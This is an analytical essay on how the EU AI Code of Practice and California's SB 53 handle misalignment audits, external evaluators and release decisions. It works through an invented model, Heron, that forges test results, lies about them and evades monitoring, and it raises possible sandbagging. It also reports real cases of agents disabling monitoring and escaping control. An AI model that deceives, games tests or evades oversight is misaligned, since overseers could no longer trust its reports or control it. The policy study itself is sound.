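Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its chains of thought and its activations (the numbers it computes internally). The teams should also get relevant training data and the model's specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. Alignment auditors need the specification more than most testers do, because without it they have no clear way to tell which behaviour was unintended.

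Appendix 3.4 also mentions access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That version is very useful for measuring dangerous abilities because it will not refuse to answer. But it is a poor guide to the tendencies of the model customers will use, because safety training may have changed those tendencies. An alignment audit would also need the release version.

Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three indications of this expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Teams must also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

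The appendix gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. Although it is only an example, evaluators can cite it when a developer offers them a few days. Four weeks is longer than METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, and much shorter than the four months that Apollo Research will have at OpenAI.

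The word "appropriate" gives developers more discretion over how much access evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. A developer could give its own staff the model's activations but give outsiders only the model's answers, and defend both decisions as appropriate.

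The chapter does not prescribe a test for misalignment, a set of scenarios or a number of runs. Measure 3.2 lists simulations, red-teaming and "model organisms" among its examples of methods. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour or check whether their tests detect it. A developer may use any or none of these methods, but it must match the state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. On paper, this standard is demanding, because a company could not defend a weak alignment test by showing that its competitors' tests were just as weak.

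In practice, each developer makes the first judgement about where the forefront lies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is a little too strong for signatories, who commit under Measure 10.1 to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and to justify their choice of state-of-the-art methods to the AI Office. But they have to give this justification only if the AI Office asks, and the public does not see it.

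### Outside evaluators, and two ways to do without them

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. The requirement applies to each systemic risk, so a developer that hired biologists to test whether the model could help with weapons would still need someone qualified to evaluate loss of control. Appendix 3 entitles external evaluators to adequate access, information and time, just as it does internal teams. The developer may not store or analyse the external evaluators' test runs without their express permission.

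"Independent" means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Accenture would have some difficulty meeting that definition because of its business ties to Anthropic. Transluce, which OpenAI does not pay, would meet it more easily. Most evaluators will fall somewhere between these two, and the glossary does not specify how large a fee creates dependence.

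A developer may proceed without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones but fails to appoint any. It must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable concession in a field with few qualified evaluators, but the appendix does not distinguish between reasons for the failure. Suppose the only suitable evaluators refuse to work with Heron's developer because it insists on approving everything they publish. The developer could say that its search had failed. The AI Office could reply that the developer had never made a serious offer, but it would find little in the text about publication terms to support that argument.

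The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The idea is that a developer should not have to repeat the whole exercise for a minor variant of a model that has already gone through it. The developer picks a "safe reference model", which is normally one that has completed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also serve, even though it never went through the assessment. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

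1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. Negligible differences, and small gains that don't materially increase the risk, do not count.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that it could reasonably foresee leading to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

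Only capabilities need a benchmark score. Propensities enter through differences that the developer already knows about.

For example, suppose Heron's developer retrains Heron until it forges results in only one run in 1,000. The developer completes the full assessment, with outside evaluators, and releases the model. Six months later, the developer has a cheaper successor, Heron Mini. To make Mini good at programming, the developer has used a new kind of training that rewards it whenever its code appears to pass a test. The figures are invented.

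| | Heron | Heron Mini | How it enters Appendix 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on a general benchmark | 71% | 70% | The developer must compare the scores |
| Score on a test of ability to evade monitoring | 30% | 28% | The developer must compare the scores |
| Runs in which the model forges a result | 1 in 1,000 | 300 in 1,000 | Only if the developer knows of the difference |

Mini easily passes the benchmark comparison, but it is also 300 times as likely to forge a result, because the new training rewarded it for looking successful. If the developer has never measured forgery in Mini, it knows of no difference in propensities, so it may conclude that it doesn't need outside evaluators to assess the risk of loss of control.

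The AI Office could reasonably reply that reward hacking is a well-known result of this kind of training, so the change in method is good reason to suspect a higher risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The exception covers only the use of outside evaluators and some other duties, so the developer must still run its own evaluations of Mini. If those include a test of honesty, it will discover the problem and lose the exception.

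But if the developer has read "and/or" narrowly and tested only Mini's abilities, its own evaluations won't reveal the forgery either. The two gaps then reinforce each other, because the developer does not look for a change in behaviour and, having found none, does not have to invite anyone else to look. A fairly small amendment would fix this by requiring developers to compare propensity scores as well as capability scores, although people would first have to agree on a propensity benchmark worth comparing.

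The same exception also applies to access after release. Measure 3.5 normally requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, including its chains of thought where available. If those evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 gives no comparable protection to evaluators who work before release. The developer of a model like Mini would not have to provide access after release either if its claim to the exception held.

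### Deciding who is qualified

The AI Office has started to clarify what the Code leaves vague about outside evaluators. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of evaluators whom developers hire under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave experience in evaluating capabilities, "propensities" and safeguards as examples of relevant expertise. This suggests that the AI Office expects outside evaluators to examine more than capabilities, although the workshop's selection criteria have no legal force.

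On July 15, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, describes the proposal as the office's current view, which may change as the field develops. Published scores could make it harder to abuse the exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. If the AI Office had rated a dozen evaluators as qualified and independent, a developer would have to explain why it could not appoint any of them.

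On November 27, the AI Office called for participants in a second workshop, on embedded evaluation, to be held online in January 2027. It defines embedded evaluators as having employee-like access over an extended period. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* cover much of what evaluators and companies argued about in the autumn, including whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if the missing material affects its conclusions. The AI Office also raises the possibility of grading embedded evaluators itself and of requiring cooling-off periods for them. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

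Although the January workshop will not produce binding rules, it could change what signatories have to do, because they have promised evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for loss of control, it could expect signatories to provide for it without rewriting the Code. The AI Office has so far only asked for proposals.

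## The EU Code of Practice: who decides that a model may be released

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. But under Measure 4.1 the developer itself chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, explains that choice in writing and judges whether its model meets them.

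Measure 4.2 covers more than release. It applies to "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model, and the glossary's definition of use includes use by the signatory. A company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could not simply keep using it internally. But because the full assessment is due only before release, a developer already using a model internally may not yet have made any determination that could stop that use.

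### What the criteria must contain

The developer sets out its criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. For loss of control, as for the other three compulsory risks, the criteria must include tiers, which are levels of risk that a model may reach as it becomes more capable. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter shows several limits on how a developer may draw them up:

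- The tiers must be measurable. "Dangerously independent" would not do unless the developer also specified what score or observation would show it.
- The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. If it reaches the top of the scale, the developer has to add a higher tier.
- The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier calls for. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.
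- The decision must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that somebody bypasses or switches off.
- The developer must justify in writing how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

These rules constrain the developer but let it choose the numbers. The safety margin need only be "appropriate". A developer can satisfy the requirement for an unreached tier by adding one that no model will reach for years. The developer also decides what follows from each tier, so reaching one does not automatically make a risk unacceptable.

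The rule on tendencies is looser still, because tiers "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". Signatories must therefore define tiers by what a model can do, but can choose whether to include what it tends to do. The word "may" clearly makes this optional, whereas the "and/or" in the testing rules is open to argument. Leaving tendencies optional has a practical justification, since tests of ability are easier to standardise. But it is an odd choice for loss of control, a risk that the Code itself traces partly to misalignment and deception.

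### Two sets of criteria for Heron

Suppose Heron's developer has retrained the model, and it now forges its test results much less often. In 1,000 runs in the simulated software company, it forges results and lies about it 20 times, or 2 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate on this test is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. In a second test, the testers tell Heron to get around the developer's monitoring, and it succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts.

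The figures are invented, but misbehaviour does occur at such rates. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent) when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026.

Under the Code, the developer sets its tiers for loss of control, compares Heron's results with them after applying a safety margin, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It might have used either of the following two sets of criteria to define the tiers.

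| | Criteria A | Criteria B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | The model completes day-long software tasks unsupervised at least half the time | The same |
| Tier 2 | The model evades monitoring in at least 50% of attempts | The same, *or* the model evades monitoring in at least 10% of attempts and deceives a supervisor, unprompted, in more than 1% of runs |
| Tier 3 | The model copies itself to an outside server in at least 5% of attempts | The same |
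| Safety margin | The developer treats 40% as if it were 50% | The same, and it treats 0.5% as if it were 1% |
| Rule for release | At tier 2 or above, the risk is acceptable only if a separate system checks every action before it takes effect | The same |
| Heron's results | 30% evasion, so tier 1 | 30% evasion and 2% deception, so tier 2 |
| Decision | Release | No release, because Heron has no such system |

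Both sets of criteria contain measurable tiers, including one that Heron has not reached, and a safety margin, and the developer could write a justification for either set. The 2 per cent has no effect on Heron's tier under Criteria A, but under Criteria B it keeps Heron off the market until the developer adds the checking system or retrains the model, and then assesses it again.

### What the AI Office could object to

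The AI Office could not reject Criteria A merely for lacking a limit on deception, since the Code makes such a limit optional, but it could challenge the developer's reasoning. The developer must take into account everything it learned in its risk assessment, including the 20 forgeries, and explain how its criteria ensure that the risk of losing control of Heron is acceptable. A justification that ignored known deception would look weak. The developer might answer that it had considered the forgeries and concluded that Heron is not good enough at evading its monitors for them to matter.

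That answer depends on the 30 per cent figure being right, and the forgeries give the AI Office a reason to doubt it. A model that lies about its work may also have held back when the testers asked it to evade monitoring. The safety margin is supposed to cover this kind of under-elicitation, so the AI Office could ask why ten percentage points were enough and what the testers did to rule out deliberate underperformance. This is probably its best argument on Criteria A, although it uses the deception only as evidence about ability. If further tests confirmed the 30 per cent, the remaining disagreement would be about how much deception is acceptable, which the Code doesn't settle.

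The AI Office would have less to object to under Criteria B, because the developer has held Heron back. The office could still ask how the developer arrived at the 1 per cent figure. A forged software test and a lie about a disabled safeguard would each count as one deception, although the second is far more worrying. The office could also ask whether the developer was still using Heron on its own code, because Measure 4.2 restricts use as well as sale.

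Suppose the developer then tries to fix the problem by training Heron on examples of forgery until the measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent, which is low enough to pass. Heron may have become more honest, or it may have learned to forge results in ways that the test does not catch. The Code requires developers to report the limitations of their safeguards, and gives the example that training on undesirable behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

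The developer could also change the criteria instead of the model. It may update its framework "as appropriate", so it could raise the limit on deception from 1 per cent to 5. It would have to record the change and the reason for it in a changelog, and the AI Office could reasonably suspect that it had chosen the new limit to fit Heron's score. A developer that had started with Criteria A, which has no limit on deception, would have had no such change to explain, so the Code exposes a company that sets itself a strict limit to more awkward questions than one that sets none.

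A developer might try a third route and argue that Heron adds little to the danger from models already on the market. Companies' frameworks can allow this argument through a "marginal risk" clause. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said after a July 2026 meeting with signatories that developers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This stricter rule means developers can't ordinarily rely on the argument, but it doesn't specify how much deception would make a model too risky to release.

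### Who decides inside the company

The Code does not specify who must approve a release. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The measure also describes one arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be adequate. In that arrangement, the executives who manage the risk also run the business that creates it, for example as head of research or head of product. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must have no responsibility for research or products. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the process.

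The chief risk officer at Heron's developer could therefore object to Criteria A without any commercial interest in the launch. But Measure 8.1 gives that officer no veto, and a company could let its head of product make the final decision. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and offers developers a detailed checklist.

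Outside parties influence the release decision only if the developer lets them. In its framework, the developer must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" the views of governments and other outside parties influence the decision. It must also report whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed the decision. A developer that released a model against the evaluators' advice could comply by reporting that it had read the advice and not followed it.

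### What the AI Office receives, and when

Suppose the developer adopts Criteria A and plans to release Heron on Monday, March 1, 2027. The Code's deadlines would then fall as follows.

| Latest date | What the developer must have done |
| --- | --- |
| February 15 | Confirmed its framework, including the tiers, through its own internal approvals |
| February 22 | Given the AI Office the unredacted framework, if it confirmed it on February 15 |
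| March 1 | Given the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version if it qualifies for a delay |
| March 22 | Given the AI Office the full Model Report after a delay of 15 business days |

A company's first framework is also due within four weeks after it notifies the Commission about the model. An established developer will usually have sent in its framework long before a new release, but the AI Office might have only a week to read the criteria in a first framework before the model goes on sale. The Code also does not clearly bar the developer from changing the criteria during the last two weeks. If the developer confirmed a change on February 26, the AI Office might not see it until March 5.

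The AI Office would learn about the 2 per cent from the Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model and provides its specification. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why it accepts the risks, and to state the size of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the developer supplies all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. Under Measure 7.4, it also provides any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The developer may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

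These requirements are demanding, and a regulator who read such a report closely could learn much about how the developer reached its decision. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare misbehaviour. If 2 per cent of transcripts contain a forgery, five random transcripts have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and the AI Office would need about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more, and the developer must in any case supply particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

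The developer may use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also provide an interim report without delay. This report must contain the justification required by Measure 7.2 and, under Measure 7.5, any information about material changes in the wider risks. The Code's examples include a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. The interim report need not contain the evaluation results, so for up to three weeks after the launch the AI Office might have the developer's reasons for releasing Heron without the evidence for them.

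Even when the full report arrives on time, the developer does not wait for a reply, so the AI Office would need something like interim measures to stop the launch. Its main later opportunities to act come when the developer updates the report. The developer must do this at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and whenever it has reason to believe something has materially undermined its justification. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

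### The case against self-declaration

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the civil society groups that want the EU to verify developers' claims, object to this reliance on the developer's own account. In an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, they argued in November 2026 that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year, as the latest models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. According to Uuk, they want the EU to fully enforce the Code as well as the Act, and to also check what developers report about their use of computing power.

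Verification would catch a developer that reported 0.2 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent, but it would take more people than the AI Office has had. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), whereas the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit. Verification also would not settle the choice between Criteria A and Criteria B. Heron's developer could report every figure truthfully under either set, and the AI Office could confirm them all without learning whether 2 per cent was acceptable.

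The drafters finished their work sixteen months before the letter, so the Code contains no direct answer to it. The closest they come to a defence is a recital stating that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". It also encourages developers to improve on existing methods, and a fixed test could discourage that. This is a good reason not to have written "1 per cent" into the Code in 2025. Each company designs its own scenarios, so 1 per cent could describe very different models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

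It is a weaker reason for making limits on propensities optional. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and that principle favours stricter requirements where the science is uncertain. Before the Code existed, a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also found that 98 per cent of experts considered third-party audits before deployment technically feasible, and that between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would reduce it. But the experts were judging the value of audits, and may still have disagreed about what result a model should have to reach.

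The drafters could have left that disagreement unresolved and still required every signatory to set its own limit on deception for loss of control. Heron's developer might then have chosen a lenient figure, such as 5 per cent, but it would have had to defend the figure to the AI Office in writing.

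## California's SB 53: publishing assessments and keeping one's own promises

California, like the EU Code, lets each developer choose its own safety standards, but then holds the developer to them by law. Under SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, the largest AI companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's promise to check its models for misalignment before release. But SB 53 does not require any company to make that promise, and a company that has made it can later remove it from its framework.

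### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

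Most of the relevant duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law without risking a fine under it.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

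- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last of these covers loss of control, but only when the harm could be enormous. The hypothetical model Heron still forges its test results in 2 per cent of runs after retraining, but forged software tests are unlikely to kill 50 people. They might if a customer used Heron to test the software that runs a power grid, but even then a court would have to decide whether forging the results meant that Heron had "evaded" its supervisor's control.

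### What a framework must describe

A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. Four of them bear on alignment:

- setting and assessing thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk"
- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them
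- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The item on internal use comes closest to requiring an alignment audit. A developer can hardly explain how it would handle a model that gets around its monitors without considering whether the model might try. The item also covers models that never leave the company, which may fall outside the AI Act altogether. But it leaves the same gap as the AI Act, because Heron's developer could promise to test only whether Heron can evade its monitors. The item on thresholds mentions only capabilities, while the EU Code also includes an optional reference to propensities.

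The item on third parties probably doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, although it sounds as if it does. A developer that never used them could say so in its framework. The Attorney General might object that "we don't" is not an approach. The developer could answer that SB 53 separately requires it to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each model, and that the extent can be zero. The legislative history supports the developer's reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft, said that the bill set no particular standards and only made developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

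### What the developer publishes at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For a smaller developer, the report covers little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in the system card it would have published anyway.

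Heron's developer could probably satisfy SB 53 by stating, truthfully, that it assessed loss of control under its own framework, found the risk low and used no outside evaluators. It would not have to report the 20 forgeries in 1,000 runs unless they formed part of its catastrophic risk assessment. Even then, it would have to publish only a summary, and it could redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain each redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

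SB 53 does not make a model's release depend on the result of its assessment. A developer whose framework allowed it could conclude that Heron posed a catastrophic risk, publish that conclusion and release Heron the same day. No state agency would have to read the report first.

For models in internal use, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They could give the state a warning about a model months before its release, but SB 53 gives the office no power to test the model or stop the company from using it.

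SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about how well they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Heron's developer would therefore be in more legal trouble if it falsely claimed to have run a deception test than if it admitted that it had never run one.

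### When a model deceives its developer

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of incident is a clear case of misalignment, in which a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

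A model's deception counts as a reportable incident only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The first condition is sensible, since otherwise every successful alignment test would produce an incident report. But it also means that developers don't necessarily have to tell the state about deception their auditors find when testing for it.

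The other categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so they did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, which is not obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

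A later case seems closer to the statutory wording. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI would have had to report this if the agents had used deception in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself first judges whether both conditions were met.

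### The bills that would have gone further

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess their models and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have prohibited the release or use of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

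SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, which SB 53 does not do, but it would not have specified how honest a model must be. Lawyers would have had to apply the "unreasonable risk" standard case by case, and a habitually dishonest model could have passed if its dishonesty seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 drew on their report. The July 2025 draft, with the committee's amendments, was still much stronger than the law Newsom signed that September.

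| Subject | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The developer describes "in specific detail" its procedures for assessing catastrophic risk, including from models that evade control | The developer describes how it "approaches" its thresholds and assessments |
| Outside testers | It reports how much access they had before release, whether they were independent and what it stopped them from disclosing | It reports the extent of their involvement |
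| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | It publishes its reasons for going ahead | The release report need not give reasons |
| Reportable loss of control | Causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Causes death or bodily injury |
| Reportable deception by a model | Any deception to subvert monitoring, outside a test for it | The same, if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
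| Reports to the Attorney General | Contracts may not stop employees or outside risk assessors from reporting violations | Contracts may not stop employees who work on the relevant risks |
| Annual independent audit | From 2030 | None |

The best-known provision that legislators cut from SB 53 was an annual compliance audit. Starting January 1, 2030, an independent auditor would have examined only whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days, according to the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The committee chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has since adopted annual audits, and California has added rules for AI auditors.

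Some of the less noticed changes matter more for alignment. The words "damage to rights in money or property" might well have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, since OpenAI lost control of its models and another company had to deal with the consequences. The clause on contracts would have let outside evaluators take evidence of a violation to the Attorney General even if their contracts forbade it. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic work under contracts that limit what they may publish, and SB 53 as enacted gives them no such protection.

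### How a promise becomes enforceable

The remaining duty is to comply with one's own framework, and how much that requires depends on the framework's wording. The table shows three promises that Heron's developer might make, under two scenarios. In the first, the developer releases Heron without testing its honesty. In the second, it runs the test, finds 20 forgeries in 1,000 runs and releases Heron anyway.

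| Promise in the framework | No test before release | Test finds 2% deception, then release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We assess misalignment where we consider it appropriate." | Probably no violation | No violation |
| "Before each release, we test the final model for deception." | Violation | No violation |
| "We test each model for deception before release, and we do not release a model that deceives a supervisor in more than 1% of runs." | Violation | Violation |

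A developer that made the last promise would have written its own alignment audit, including a pass condition and a ban on releasing a model that fails. SB 53 binds every large developer within its scope, whereas companies may decline to sign the EU Code.

Most of the wording on external testing that Charnock and colleagues collected from companies' frameworks is closer to the first promise. To prove that Anthropic or Google DeepMind had failed to use outside testers "as appropriate", the Attorney General would have to show that outside testing was appropriate for a particular model even though the company had decided it wasn't. OpenAI's "when available and feasible" is slightly easier to enforce, because the Attorney General could ask whether a qualified evaluator had been available.

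OpenAI makes firmer promises elsewhere in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates "High" in any of the framework's risk areas until it has put safeguards in place. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, these include protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That is a stronger consequence than any in SB 53, but it depends on what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

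OpenAI chooses what to promise in its Preparedness Framework, but since January California law has required it to keep those promises. Nolan's description of the framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement is therefore now only partly correct. Promises in a blog post or a model's specification do not carry the same duty, so a company worried about enforcement can put its more ambitious commitments there.

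A developer can also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve the change and sets no standard for the justification. Suppose Heron's developer drops its 1 per cent limit on February 26, 2027, and releases the model on March 1. It would have until March 28 to publish the change, so customers could use Heron for nearly four weeks while the old promise was still on the company's website.

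The Attorney General could challenge that manoeuvre. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, so arguably the published version binds the company until it posts a new one. Leaving the old version online could also count as a misleading statement about compliance. But a developer that published the change first would avoid both arguments. The framework must describe how the company revises it, so a company can make its promises harder to withdraw. If it promised 90 days' notice of any change to its alignment tests, it would have to keep that promise too, at least until it had properly changed the notice rule.

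The penalty is small for companies of this size. For the smallest large developer, $1 million is just under 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so if a developer skipped ten promised tests, the Attorney General could argue for ten penalties and the developer for one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or rival that noticed the broken promise could only complain.

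### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, and Sam Altman announced that it was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had failed to put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for such a model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

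OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need the safeguards.

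The first of two disagreements was about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that it did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. A clarification that arrives with the model is convenient for the developer. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, which OpenAI had to publish and justify as such. If it only explained the original meaning, OpenAI had nothing more to do. Companies have a reason to write unclear frameworks, because a court might hesitate to penalise them for adopting one reasonable reading.

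The second disagreement was about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had been more cautious about hacking. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, it explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking but was treating it as High anyway, "activating the associated safeguards". If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

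The phrase "activating the associated safeguards" could also matter under the ban on false statements. If those safeguards included the ones against misalignment, and OpenAI had not activated them, the sentence containing the phrase was false. OpenAI would then have to show that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The framework's ambiguity would help OpenAI show this.

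A victory for the Midas Project would not have established a duty to audit GPT-5.3-Codex for misalignment. The promise concerned safeguards, which might detect deception as it happened, and OpenAI could have provided them without measuring how often the model deceived anyone. Nolan later described them as safeguards for large-scale internal use, so a breach might have had more to do with OpenAI's own use of the model than with its release to customers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed and avoid "violating or lying about it".

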